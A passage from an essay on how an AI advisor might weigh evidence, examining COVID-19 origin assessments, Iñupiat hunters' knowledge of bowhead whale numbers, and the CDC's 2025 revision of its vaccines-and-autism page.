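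The weight of the missing evidence depends on how good the agencies' access was. Suppose they had a 30% chance of finding signs of the virus if the institute had held it, and no chance of finding a false sign. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers a 50% belief that the institute held the virus to about 41%. If their chance was 90%, the ratio is 0.1 and the belief falls to about 9%. Only people who know what the agencies could see inside the institute can say which figure is closer, and that information is usually secret.

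In January 2025 the CIA moved from being undecided to favouring a laboratory origin. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the change followed a fresh analysis of existing information, not new intelligence. The agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely than a natural origin", and said both were still plausible. If those are the only two possibilities, a 51% probability of a research-related origin would make the statement true, so a small shift in the agency's estimate could have been enough to change its public position.

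U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a council memo from the same month, which the group obtained by suing ODNI. According to the memo, two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but redactions hide the agencies' names and the details of the reporting. The letter ODNI (2026) sent with the memo lists material withheld by seven other agencies and departments.

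The joint reports from 2021 and 2023 both attributed the disagreement largely to how differently agencies weigh intelligence reporting against scientific publications and treat the gaps in each. The agencies had no shared ranking of the two kinds of evidence.

### The market and the genes

Scientists have mostly studied the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild animals and where many of the first known patients worked or shopped. In a 2022 paper in *Science*, Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Worobey put the chance of such a coincidence at "1 in 10,000" if the virus had come from a laboratory, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

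That figure depends on assumptions about how a laboratory leak would have spread. If all places in Wuhan were equally probable, an infected researcher would have been unlikely to start a cluster at one particular market. But crowded markets spread disease well, so the probability is higher if the virus circulated unnoticed before reaching one. The early case definition included a link to the market, which led doctors to look for cases connected to it. This could have exaggerated the clustering, although it explains less well why patients without such a link also lived nearby.

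In the second *Science* paper, Jonathan Pekar and colleagues studied two early branches of the virus. They simulated how an epidemic would grow and concluded that the virus had probably jumped to humans at least twice. Repeated jumps are easier to explain with a market full of infected animals than with a laboratory, though a single jump would be compatible with either origin. The researchers originally reported a likelihood ratio of about 60 in favour of two jumps over one, but corrected it to about 4 after other people found errors in the code. For someone who started at even odds, the correction lowers the probability of two jumps from 98% to about 80%.

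In 2024, a team that included Worobey and the virologist Angela Rasmussen reported in *Cell* that swabs from some market stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it, such as raccoon dogs. Chinese investigators had taken the swabs after the market closed on 1 January 2020, weeks after the first infections, so infected people could have left the virus there. Jesse Bloom, another virologist, analysed the same swabs and found that samples with more raccoon dog material did not tend to contain more virus. The swabs show that animals capable of catching the virus were at the market, but nobody has found an infected one.

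These studies share many authors and rely on data collected by Chinese authorities, so they are not fully independent. Together they still give a natural origin more direct support than anything published gives a laboratory origin. When the Department of Energy's low-confidence judgement became public, Rasmussen told NPR that it did not "negate the affirmative evidence" for an animal origin (Michigan Public, 2023). She was right that the announcement gave outside scientists nothing new to examine. But the department may have had evidence it could not show them, and an outsider can reasonably treat its judgement as testimony from someone with unusual access.

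A judgment of "likely, with low confidence" therefore differs from a scientific finding. The agencies use all their evidence to judge where the virus came from, and ask readers to trust them. A paper such as Worobey's answers a narrower question, about where early patients lived, in a way that others can check. The error in the Pekar paper came to light because outsiders could read the code, whereas nobody outside the government can look for a similar mistake in the CIA's reasoning. But a finding about patients' homes can be entirely correct without settling where the first person caught the virus.

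### The WHO advisory group

The World Health Organization (WHO) asked 27 independent experts to assess both scientific papers and government reports. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), they concluded that the available scientific data best supported an animal origin. They found that the market had played a significant role in early spread, but could not determine whether the virus first infected people there. They found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation, and no new support for the theory that frozen food brought the virus to Wuhan.

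The WHO group could neither rule out nor establish a laboratory accident because it lacked the necessary records. WHO had asked China for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale, and information about research and safety in Wuhan's laboratories, but China had not provided them (WHO, 2025). The group had also asked Germany and the United States for information and had not received everything it needed.

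This affects how to read the statement that most published evidence supports an animal origin. Scientists could study the market because some data from it became available, but they could not study staff health records at the institute. The published literature would therefore contain more evidence about the market even if a laboratory accident had occurred, much as published antidepressant trials show mostly positive results. The missing records are not evidence of a leak, though, because the Chinese government has also withheld information about the animal trade, which could also be embarrassing.

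Three members of the group, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before the report's publication.

### Official certainty since 2025

In 2025, the Trump administration replaced some government pages about COVID-19 with the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), which presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. Several of its five numbered arguments conflict with what US intelligence had already published.

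| White House argument | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The virus has a feature not found in nature | If this means the site on its spike protein that helps it infect cells, the Intelligence Community found similar sites in other natural coronaviruses, though not in its closest relatives |
| All cases came from a single introduction | Pekar and colleagues favour two, and a single one would fit either origin |
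| The institute did risky research at inadequate safety levels | ODNI largely agrees about safety, but found no direct evidence of an incident that could have caused the pandemic |
| Researchers there had COVID-like symptoms in autumn 2019 | ODNI judged that this supports neither hypothesis |
| Evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now | The market studies are such evidence, and some earlier searches for an animal source took years or failed |

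The argument about safety is the strongest, and it makes an accident more plausible. But the page goes much further than the CIA, which had called its judgement low-confidence a few months earlier.

In May 2026, James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on a review for the director of national intelligence, testified that managers had suppressed analysts' views. Senators Paul and Johnson (2026) sent his written testimony to the CIA's director. Erdman said that in late 2022, eight of the ten people on the CIA's COVID-19 team favoured a laboratory origin, nearly all with low confidence. He said managers asked for a reassessment after a new report appeared to contradict them. By his account, six of the team's seven technical experts still favoured a laboratory origin by March 2023, but managers without that expertise changed the conclusion to say the precise origin might never be known. He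 also said that the National Intelligence Council had decided its own position by a five-to-one vote and left no other explanation for it.

If this is accurate, the CIA's undecided position in 2023 was poor evidence of what its specialists thought. But Erdman relied partly on other whistleblowers and presented his testimony as support for the administration's aims. The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater", according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins*. Even by Erdman's account, most of the specialists had low confidence, so his testimony is stronger evidence about how the CIA handled disagreement than about where the virus came from.

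In June, the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released further documents. Her office's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, states the laboratory origin as fact and gives no probability or confidence level. It accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of manipulating the agencies' assessments. Evidence that an official influenced an assessment is a reason to trust that assessment less, but it doesn't show that the opposite conclusion is true.

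More records may still come out. In November, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired CIA officer disputes ODNI's claim that it can't release more. The officer says the reports were still readable after redaction.

### Ranking by type alone

An AI advisor that always put official sources above scientific papers would have changed its answer in 2025 without any new public evidence about the virus. It would also have to choose between official sources. ODNI's 2023 report and the White House page both come from the US government, and the Chinese government's official position is that a laboratory leak is extremely unlikely. An official source deserves weight when it had access to evidence others lacked and described that evidence carefully. By that test, the 2023 report deserves more weight than the White House page, although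 the page is newer and comes from a higher office.

Always putting peer-reviewed papers first would cause different mistakes. The advisor might treat the map of early cases as proof of where the first infection happened, or take the lack of papers about an accident as evidence that none occurred. It could also say little about whether the institute's staff had COVID-19 in 2019, since the most useful public account comes from intelligence agencies. The agencies also cite journal articles throughout their assessments, and the WHO group reviewed intelligence reports, so an advisor that counted each source separately would count some evidence twice.

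An AI advisor should ask who was in a position to know each part of the answer. Epidemiologists are best placed to say where early patients lived, and virologists can best judge whether a feature of the virus occurs in nature. Intelligence agencies may know more about which samples the Wuhan Institute of Virology held. On the overall question, an advisor could reasonably tell a user that the published evidence and most virologists favour an animal origin, that US agencies are divided and mostly unsure, and that records China has not shared could change the answer. If the user asks about the CIA in particular, the advisor should include the words "low confidence" and explain what they mean.

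## Indigenous knowledge and the count of bowhead whales

Intelligence agencies sometimes deserve weight because they had access that nobody else had. Iñupiat whale hunters in northern Alaska had similar access in the 1970s. They spent every spring on the sea ice along the bowhead whales' migration route, and they thought the US government was missing many whales in its counts. Their understanding of the whales was a form of Indigenous knowledge, which an Indigenous people builds up and passes on through long contact with a place. Like a patient's knowledge of an illness, it comes from experience, but many people have pooled it over generations.

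### The ban of 1977

Commercial whalers killed most of the bowheads in the western Arctic between 1848 and 1915. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), an intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, later protected the species but let Indigenous people keep hunting it for food. Tillman, in *Introduction* (1980), explains why the IWC became worried about this hunt. Alaskan hunters landed an average of 10 bowheads a year from 1945 to 1969, but 30 a year from 1970 to 1977. In 1977 they landed 29 and struck another 82 that got away, and nobody knew how many of those died.

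Government observers had started counting whales from the ice near Point Barrow, where they swim past in a lead, a long crack of open water. The observers saw 352 whales in 1976 and 327 in 1977. Allowing for the hours when nobody could watch raised these figures to 762 and 715. The IWC's scientific committee knew that some whales might have passed underwater or through leads further out, so it put the population at 600 to 2,000, with a best estimate of 1,300. That was 7% to 11% of the number before commercial whaling. In June 1977, the IWC banned the hunt. In December it replaced the ban with a quota for 1978 of 12 whales landed or 18 struck, whichever came first.

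The alarm was reasonable if the count was roughly right, because 111 strikes would equal 8.5% of a population of 1,300. But senior whaling captains said that whales also travelled under the ice and far offshore, where the observers couldn't see them. North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* quotes one of them, Harry Brower Sr.: "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting."

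Government scientists believed that bowheads kept to open water in spring. Krogman, in *Sampling Strategy for Enumerating the Western Arctic Population of the Bowhead Whale* (1980), divided the population into five parts:

*T* = *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃ + *C*₄ + *C*₅

Here *C*₁ is the number of whales that pass the camp during the count, *C*₂ the number that pass before it, *C*₃ the number that pass after it, *C*₄ the number that never pass, and *C*₅ the number that pass too far out for observers to see. Krogman thought *C*₂, *C*₃ and *C*₄ were small. He had little data on *C*₅ and guessed from field experience that it was at most 30% of *C*₁. Estimates from this period also assumed that the migration stopped whenever ice closed the lead, so they left out any whales that passed at those times.

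### Listening under the ice

In 1981, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) transferred responsibility for the count to the hunters' organisation, the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission. The North Slope Borough, the region's Iñupiat-controlled government, took it over a year later. The borough's biologists took the captains' objections seriously and worked with acoustics researchers to test them. North Slope Borough's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census* explains that a whale's call reaches several underwater microphones at slightly different times, and that these delays show where the whale is.

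Cummings and Holliday (1985), in *Passive acoustic location of bowhead whales in a population census*, tested the claim about whales offshore. They located 182 sounds over 48 hours, and 53% came from at least 3 km away. Observers saw 242 whales in that time, all within 3 km. But the number of sounds did not correspond to the number of whales in view, so the researchers could not count whales from sounds alone.

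Researchers were able to test the other claim in May 1984, when ice closed the lead. Over 31 hours, they located at least 139 whales by their calls, while observers saw three. *Observations on the Ice-Breaking and Ice Navigation Behavior of Migrating Bowhead Whales* (George, Clark and colleagues, 1989) describes a similar event the next spring, when an estimated 665 whales passed in four days and observers saw 117 of them. The whales cracked ice up to 18 cm thick by pushing up with their heads, then breathed through the gap. Hunters had often described whales breaking ice about 20 cm thick. Both totals depend on working out which calls came from the same whale, but errors in that step could hardly explain the difference between 139 and three.

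Aerial surveys gave a separate check on how far out the whales travelled. *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978-1983* estimated that an average of 3,674 whales passed within view, and used aerial data to raise the total to over 4,200. Zeh and Punt (2005), in *Updated 1978-2001 abundance estimates and their correlations*, later combined aerial and acoustic data and found that about 70% of whales passed within the observers' 4 km range. The basic correction divides the number of whales within range by the share that passed within range, so 7,000 whales within range would imply a population of 10,000. That share varied a lot from year to year with the ice.

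The best measure of the original undercount comes from 1978, because scientists estimated that year's population twice. NOAA's *A Special Report to the International Whaling Commission* (1978) put it at 2,264, and the corrected figure is 4,765. Whales beyond visual range would account for a factor of about 1.4, and the rest of the increase presumably comes from closer whales that observers missed. If there were about 4,700 whales in 1977, the 111 strikes that year would have affected a little over 2% of the population, not 8.5%.

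The table below combines the 1977 and 1978 figures with later estimates from NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024). Some of the ranges come from North Slope Borough's *Ice-Based Census* and from *Bowhead and Beluga Distribution and Abundance Aerial Survey Field Report, 2025* by Goetz, Brower and colleagues (2026). For some years NOAA Fisheries gives only a relative error, and the ranges marked "about" are calculated from it.

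| Year | Method | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Ice count, with a rough allowance for missed whales | 1,300 | 600–2,000 |
| 1978, original | Ice count | 2,264 | 1,783–2,865 |
| 1978, revised | Corrected ice count | 4,765 | about 2,700–8,500 |
| 1980 | Corrected ice count | 3,885 | about 2,000–7,500 |
| 1981 | Corrected ice count | 4,467 | about 2,600–7,600 |
| 1982 | Corrected ice count | 7,395 | about 4,300–12,700 |
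| 1983 | Corrected ice count | 6,573 | about 3,400–12,700 |
| 1985 | Corrected ice count | 5,762 | about 3,500–9,400 |
| 1986 | Corrected ice count | 8,917 | about 5,900–13,500 |
| 1986 | Repeat sightings in aerial photographs | No single figure | 4,719–7,331 |
| 1987 | Corrected ice count | 5,298 | about 2,800–9,900 |
| 1988 | Corrected ice count | 6,928 | about 5,500–8,800 |
| 1993 | Corrected ice count | 8,167 | 7,100–9,400 |
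| 2001 | Corrected ice count | 10,545 | 8,200–13,500 |
| 2004 | Repeat sightings in aerial photographs | 12,631 | 7,900–19,700 |
| 2011 | Corrected ice count | 16,892 | 15,704–18,928 |
| 2011 | Repeat sightings in aerial photographs | 27,133 | about 17,800–41,300 |
| 2019 | Corrected ice count | 14,025 | 8,964–21,942 |
| 2019 | Aerial survey along set lines | 17,175 | 10,793–27,330 |

The population also grew by about 3.7% a year from 1978 to 2011, so an AI advisor that used the 2011 figure to show how wrong the 1977 count was would exaggerate the error. The lower ice count in 2019 probably doesn't show a decline, because unusually wide leads let many whales pass out of view that year. Hunters' motorboats also disturbed the migration, and *Correcting the 2019 survey abundance of Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whales for disturbance* describes an adjustment for this. NOAA and the borough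 ran another aerial survey in 2025, and Goetz and colleagues expect an estimate from it by mid-2027.

### Which claims held up

The hunters said much else about bowheads. George, Brower and colleagues, in *Traditional Knowledge, Science and Bowhead Whales*, compare their claims with later research, including these:

| Hunters' claim | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whales migrate under closed ice | Confirmed | Researchers tracked calls under the ice |
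| Whales pass beyond the observers' view | Confirmed | Some calls came from 20 km beyond the ice edge |
| Whales steer around seismic surveys, which use loud blasts to search for oil | Confirmed | Early studies found no effect, but larger ones did |
| Whales live for two or three human lifetimes | Confirmed | Recently killed whales contained pieces of 19th-century weapons |
| Whales can smell | Apparently confirmed | Anatomists found large, complex smell organs in the brain |
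| The spring migration comes in three groups | Confirmed | Aerial photographs showed groups that differed in size and sex |
| Some whales spend the summer near Barrow | Confirmed | Aerial and ship surveys found them |
| Whales give birth on the sea ice | Unconfirmed | Aerial surveys have not found any such births |
| The *ingutuk*, a small fat whale, is a separate species | Wrong | It has a different build but is not genetically distinct |

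This record is impressive, but the borough staff who compiled it worked closely with the hunters and may have been more likely to write down claims that turned out well. Nobody tested Brower's statement as a population estimate, because "a lot" gives no figure to check. The captains were right that the count was too low, but measuring the shortfall required microphones and statistics.

The mistake about the *ingutuk* mattered in May 1978, when hunters at Barrow exceeded their quota of three landed whales. Some local leaders said that two of the animals were *ingutuks* and so did not count as bowheads. The US commissioner to the IWC accepted that the disagreement was honest, but ruled that all the whales were bowheads.

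Whalers had said that the noise from seismic surveys drove whales away. The first studies did not support them, but it would have been wrong to treat those studies as a refutation, because they were too small to detect the effect reliably.

### Why the hunters knew

The hunters were most reliable about things they had often seen and had to get right. Crews, who far outnumbered the scientists, watched the same stretch of ice every spring and compared what they saw with what older hunters had told them. They also got quick feedback, since a crew that misjudged where whales would surface went home without one. Mistakes about the ice could be fatal. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop trustworthy intuition when their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they find out promptly whether they were right, both of which were true of the spring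 hunt.

Those conditions are met much less well for the claims that failed or remain open. A hunter can catch an *ingutuk* without ever learning whether it is a separate species, and few people would have many chances to watch a whale give birth. The total population is also hard to judge from one place, however well someone knows it. An advisor should therefore consider how the hunters could have learned each thing they claim, instead of giving all their claims the same weight.

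The hunters also had a strong interest in a higher count, which was a good reason to test what they said but did not justify ignoring it in the meantime. They had described a specific way the count could fail, and the committee itself had listed whales underwater and offshore as possible sources of error. Even before 1984, the hunters' testimony should have made the IWC less confident in its estimate.

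### Three ways to combine it with science

The simplest way to combine Indigenous knowledge with science is validation by science, which treats Indigenous knowledge as a source of hypotheses and tests them scientifically. This approach persuaded the IWC, whose members had no other shared way to settle the matter. It can also catch errors, as it did with the *ingutuk*. But it is slow, and a community may have to live under a bad decision while it waits for someone to fund the study. It also encourages people to treat untested claims as false.

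In 2014, the ecologist Maria Tengö and colleagues proposed an alternative, the multiple evidence base. The holders of each kind of knowledge, such as hunters and biologists, first check their own claims by their own standards. The groups then compare results, looking for agreement, gaps and contradictions. A US programme described by Noongwook and colleagues (2007) resembles this approach. It used genetics, photographs, satellite tags and the knowledge of Yupik hunters on St. Lawrence Island to study whether western Arctic bowheads form a single population. The question mattered because the IWC had briefly refused to renew the quota in 2002, mainly out of concern that there might be more than one.

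The Mi'kmaw Elders Albert and Murdena Marshall of eastern Canada developed Two-Eyed Seeing with the biologist Cheryl Bartlett. People who use it learn to see with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge through one eye and those of Western science through the other, and to use both together. It is mainly a guide to how people should learn from each other over time. The bowhead count came close to this kind of learning in the 1980s, when captains advised on where whales went and biologists adapted their equipment to find them.

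Neither approach provides a way to decide when the two sides still disagree. An AI advisor can report both views, but the IWC had to set one quota. When a factual claim affects people outside the community, the fairest way to decide seems to be a test that both sides help design and agree to in advance. Until that test is done, the claim's weight should depend on how much opportunity its holders have had to learn about the subject.

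### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that Indigenous knowledge deserves equal standing with science. In July 2021, seven professors at the University of Auckland published a letter, "In Defence of Science", in the *New Zealand Listener*. It responded to a proposal to give mātauranga Māori, the Māori knowledge tradition, parity with other bodies of knowledge in schools. The professors accepted that Indigenous knowledge matters for culture and policy, but said that it falls far short of science as a way to discover universal truths.

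More than 2,000 people signed an open letter opposing them, and New Zealand's national academy, the Royal Society Te Apārangi, called their definition of science narrow and outmoded. The academy looked into complaints about two of the professors, who were fellows, but took no disciplinary action. Both resigned as fellows in 2022.

In 2017, the Māori earth scientist Dan Hikuroa had already argued, more specifically, that parts of mātauranga Māori rest on careful observation, even when people pass them on as stories. One story tells of a giant lizard whose tail flicks from side to side where a stream reaches the coast at Matatā. Hikuroa reads it as a warning that the stream changes course. Debris flows destroyed homes there in 2005 but spared the Māori meeting grounds, whose builders had chosen safer sites.

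This example supports Hikuroa's point, but it does not show that every part of the tradition is the same kind of evidence. A pilot chemistry course in the same school reform taught that *mauri*, a life force, is present in all matter, and it is hard to see what observation could count against that. The two sides were partly arguing over the word "science". For someone weighing evidence, it matters more whether a particular claim rests on observation and whether the people who hold it could have found out if it were wrong.

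The Canadian writers Albert Howard and Frances Widdowson made a broader attack in 1996, and developed it in their book *Disrobing the Aboriginal Industry* (2008). They objected to a Northwest Territories policy that required environmental assessments to include traditional knowledge. They argued that such knowledge mixes observation with untestable spiritual beliefs, which people could use to justify harming the environment. Defenders such as the ecologist Fikret Berkes reply that traditional knowledge includes observations that people revise as conditions change.

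Howard and Widdowson are right that officials should not have to accept a claim just because of who makes it. But the bowhead case counts against their general dismissal of Indigenous knowledge, since the hunters were right about whales under the ice and the government's scientists were wrong. It also shows that people can test the hunters' observations without first judging the beliefs that accompany them.

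### What governments have required

Canada's Impact Assessment Act of 2019 requires officials assessing a major project to consider any Indigenous knowledge that people provide about it. The act does not specify how much weight to give this knowledge, so officials can consider it and still reach a different conclusion. The act also generally bars them from knowingly disclosing knowledge that someone gave in confidence without that person's written consent.

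In guidance issued in November 2022, two White House offices told US federal agencies to treat Indigenous knowledge as valid evidence, without requiring another knowledge system to validate it first. They also told agencies to warn tribes that the public might be able to obtain what they shared through freedom of information requests. The guidance was never a law, and its standing has weakened since it disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revisit scientific integrity policies adopted under President Biden. Cooperation on bowheads does not depend on the guidance, and the 2025 survey went ahead as a joint project with the borough and the hunters' organisation.

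### What AI models lack

An AI advisor with access to everything published by 1980 would probably have got the bowhead question wrong. It would have found Krogman's statement that the whales keep to open water in spring, but little of what the captains were telling biologists in person. Ranking Indigenous knowledge higher would not have helped, because an advisor can't weight evidence it hasn't seen. Today an advisor would easily find the hunters' claims, largely because scientists confirmed them and wrote them up. Knowledge that nobody has studied is still mostly missing from the published record, as is much that is useful only in one place, such as which stretch of ice is safe this week.

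Language is part of the problem. *FormosanBench* (Lin, Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested language models on Atayal, Amis and Paiwan, three Indigenous languages of Taiwan. The models did poorly at translation, speech recognition and summarising, and neither worked examples nor extra training on the languages helped much. Developers have since released much stronger models, but these still need data to learn from. The study tested only language skills, and a model could translate a hunter's account perfectly and still give it too little or too much weight.

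The text that does exist can be misleading. Judah (2025), in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, reports that people who did not speak Greenlandic, which is related to the Iñupiat's language, had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, often with machine translation. Models that learn from such pages may repeat their errors, and people may then publish what the models write.

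Collecting more material would help with accuracy, but some communities do not want outsiders to have it. Knowledge may belong to a family, or be suitable only for people with the right training. A list of fishing places or medicinal plants can also attract people who will strip them. George, Brower and colleagues advise researchers to let the community review the recorded material before publication, and to offer co-authorship. A company that copies the resulting web page into its training data has done neither, even if the page is public.

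The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out how data about Indigenous peoples should be used. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. Those who use the data should be able to show how they support the community, and should put its rights and wellbeing first. The principles were a response to the open-data movement, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but pays less attention to who has the right to share it.

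The principle of authority to control is difficult to reconcile with ordinary training. A community that changes its mind can ask a website to take down a recording, but a developer can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. A retrieval index suits the principle better, because the community can hold the documents itself, decide who may search them and withdraw them later. An advisor without access to such an index can still tell a user who asks about the ice near Barrow that local hunters are likely to be a better source than it is.

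## Vaccines and autism: when the official source changes its position

The US government raised its estimate of the bowhead population as better evidence came in. But in November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the country's main public health agency, changed its position on vaccines and autism although no major new study pointed to a link. Many evidence rankings put official health bodies near the top because these bodies usually summarise research well. An AI advisor that always deferred to the CDC would have changed its answer as soon as the CDC did.

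### The old and new wording

For years, the CDC told the public that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", and cited a 2013 study by its own researchers, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). On 19 November 2025, it changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The new text, quoted in Drug Topics' *CDC Updates Web Page* (2025), says the evidence does not support the claim that vaccines do not cause autism, because research has "not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause it.

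To justify its new position, the CDC cited a law that requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. It also pointed to official reviews from 1991 to 2021 that had found too little research on some of the vaccines babies receive. Fitch (2025) reports in *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism* that the agency also claimed health authorities had "ignored" studies supporting a link. According to Fox News, the CDC now says it made its old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

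The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page with an asterisk. According to a note, the CDC kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change.

### What the studies found

The suspicion that vaccines cause autism spread after 1998, when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children in *The Lancet*. The parents of eight of the children linked their child's problems to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

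A randomized trial that left some children without MMR for years would expose them to measles, so the evidence comes from observational studies. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 children born in Denmark from 1999 to 2010. Denmark keeps national registers of vaccinations and diagnoses, so the researchers did not have to rely on parents' memories. They followed the children from their first birthday until August 2013, by which time doctors had diagnosed 6,517 of them with autism. The rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). If 100 in 10,000 unvaccinated children were diagnosed, about 93 in 10,000 vaccinated children would be, with a range from 85 to 102.

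Autism runs in families, and parents who have an autistic child are less likely to vaccinate the next one. This could make MMR look safer than it is. Hviid's team therefore looked separately at children with autistic siblings and found no increased risk. An American study of insurance records also looked at these children separately and found no increased risk, though it had far fewer of them to compare. The table shows these results alongside three others.

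| Children | Comparison | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 537,303 born in Denmark, 1991–1998 | MMR or no MMR | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |
| 657,461 born in Denmark, 1999–2010 | MMR or no MMR | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |
| 1,929 Americans with an autistic older sibling | Two doses of MMR by age five, or none | 0.56 (0.31–1.01) |
| 1,008 Americans, 256 of them autistic | Each extra 25 units of vaccine antigens by age two | 0.999 (0.998–1.001) |
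| About 1.2 million born in Denmark, 1997–2018 | Each extra milligram of aluminium from vaccines by age two | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) for all neurodevelopmental disorders |

Antigens are the parts of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. The antigen study, which the CDC used to cite, counted those in all the vaccines a child had received. The first two Danish studies cover different children, so they are separate observations, although they use the same registers and share some researchers. The aluminium study includes many of the same children as the second Danish study.

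Japan stopped using MMR in 1993 because one component sometimes caused meningitis. Autism diagnoses in Yokohama kept rising among children born afterwards. This is weak evidence on its own, since doctors were also getting better at recognising autism, but it is hard to reconcile with MMR being a major cause.

In 2021, a Cochrane review pooled the first two Danish studies, which covered 1.2 million children, and rated the certainty of evidence as moderate. GRADE, the rating system, starts observational studies at low, and a study that finds no difference can't earn a higher grade for a large effect, so even very large studies can get a rating that sounds lukewarm. An AI advisor that passed on the word "moderate" without the numbers could leave a parent more worried than the evidence justifies.

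### How strong the CDC's argument is

The CDC's statement that studies have not ruled out a link is true, but no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Pezzulo (2026) illustrates this in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* by noting that science has not ruled out her riding Godzilla to a supermarket during the Trojan War either. It is more useful to ask how large an effect the studies could have missed. The Danish results in the example above are compatible with up to about two extra cases per 10,000 children. Between 2000 and 2022, recorded autism among American eight-year-olds rose from about 67 to about 323 per 10,000, so MMR could explain very little of the rise.

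The CDC has a better case on vaccines that babies get in their first months. Most studies looked at MMR or at thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. In a 2012 report, the US Institute of Medicine called the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Kennedy told the *Times* that large studies had found no link with MMR or thimerosal, but that gaps remained elsewhere.

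The gaps are smaller than this suggests. The antigen and aluminium studies cover many infant vaccines together, though they don't test each one separately. Some evidence also suggests that autism often begins before birth. *Voices for Vaccines Counters Claims on Vaccine Doses* (2026) mentions a study of brain tissue that found unusual arrangements of cells in layers that form during pregnancy. That study looked at only 11 autistic children, so its findings may not apply to every case. Still, a lack of separate studies on a particular vaccine leaves some uncertainty about it but isn't evidence that it causes autism.

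As evidence for a link, the CDC cited a study in which aluminium use in vaccines rose along with autism diagnoses. Many other things rose over the same years, including awareness of autism among doctors and parents. The CDC also noted that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believed vaccines had played a part. Parents often first notice signs in a child's second year, soon after several vaccinations. The psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg told KFF Health News that this is "the natural history of autism symptoms".

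Coincidences of this kind are common. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and at recent rates about 116,000 of them will be diagnosed with autism. Suppose that parents of half of these children first notice signs in the child's second year, spread evenly over its 52 weeks. Then around 4,500 families a year would notice the first signs in the four weeks after any given second-year vaccination, even if vaccines had no effect. Each family's account could be accurate about the timing without establishing what caused the autism.

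The change to the page is very weak evidence. Kennedy had publicly linked vaccines to autism for about twenty years before he ordered it. He would probably have ordered it whether or not vaccines cause autism, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The old page deserves the same scrutiny, since the CDC wants people to vaccinate and so had a motive to reassure them. But anyone could check the old statement against published studies, including several from Denmark, where the CDC has no control over the research.

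### Who objected, and what has happened since

Medical and disability organisations objected within days. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 high-quality studies, involving over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) called the new wording "false". The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, run by autistic people, also rejected it. Researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* worried about the agency's credibility. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair, welcomed the change.

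These organisations mostly rely on the same studies, so it would be a mistake to count their statements as separate evidence. The statements do show that the CDC had moved away from the view of nearly everyone who works on the subject. Official bodies elsewhere did not follow it. Britain's National Health Service tells parents there is no evidence of a link between MMR and autism. In December 2025, a WHO committee reviewed 31 studies published since 2010 and again found no causal link. It judged that the 11 studies suggesting a link had seriously flawed methods.

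In the United States, the dispute has extended from a web page to policy. *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reports that Kennedy sought access to millions of Americans' medical records through state organisations that help hospitals share them. Such records could in principle support a study like the Danish ones. But *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that his team has worked in private and missed its own deadline for answers. Tager-Flusberg called the effort "about the most closed project that I've ever heard of". By August the team had produced no evidence of a link.

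On 10 August, President Trump nevertheless ordered a reduction in childhood vaccine recommendations. Seitz and Armour note that the order does not directly mention autism, although Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. He has also proposed splitting each vaccine into five smaller doses. Manufacturers already run trials to find the lowest dose that works, so a fifth of that dose might not protect a child.

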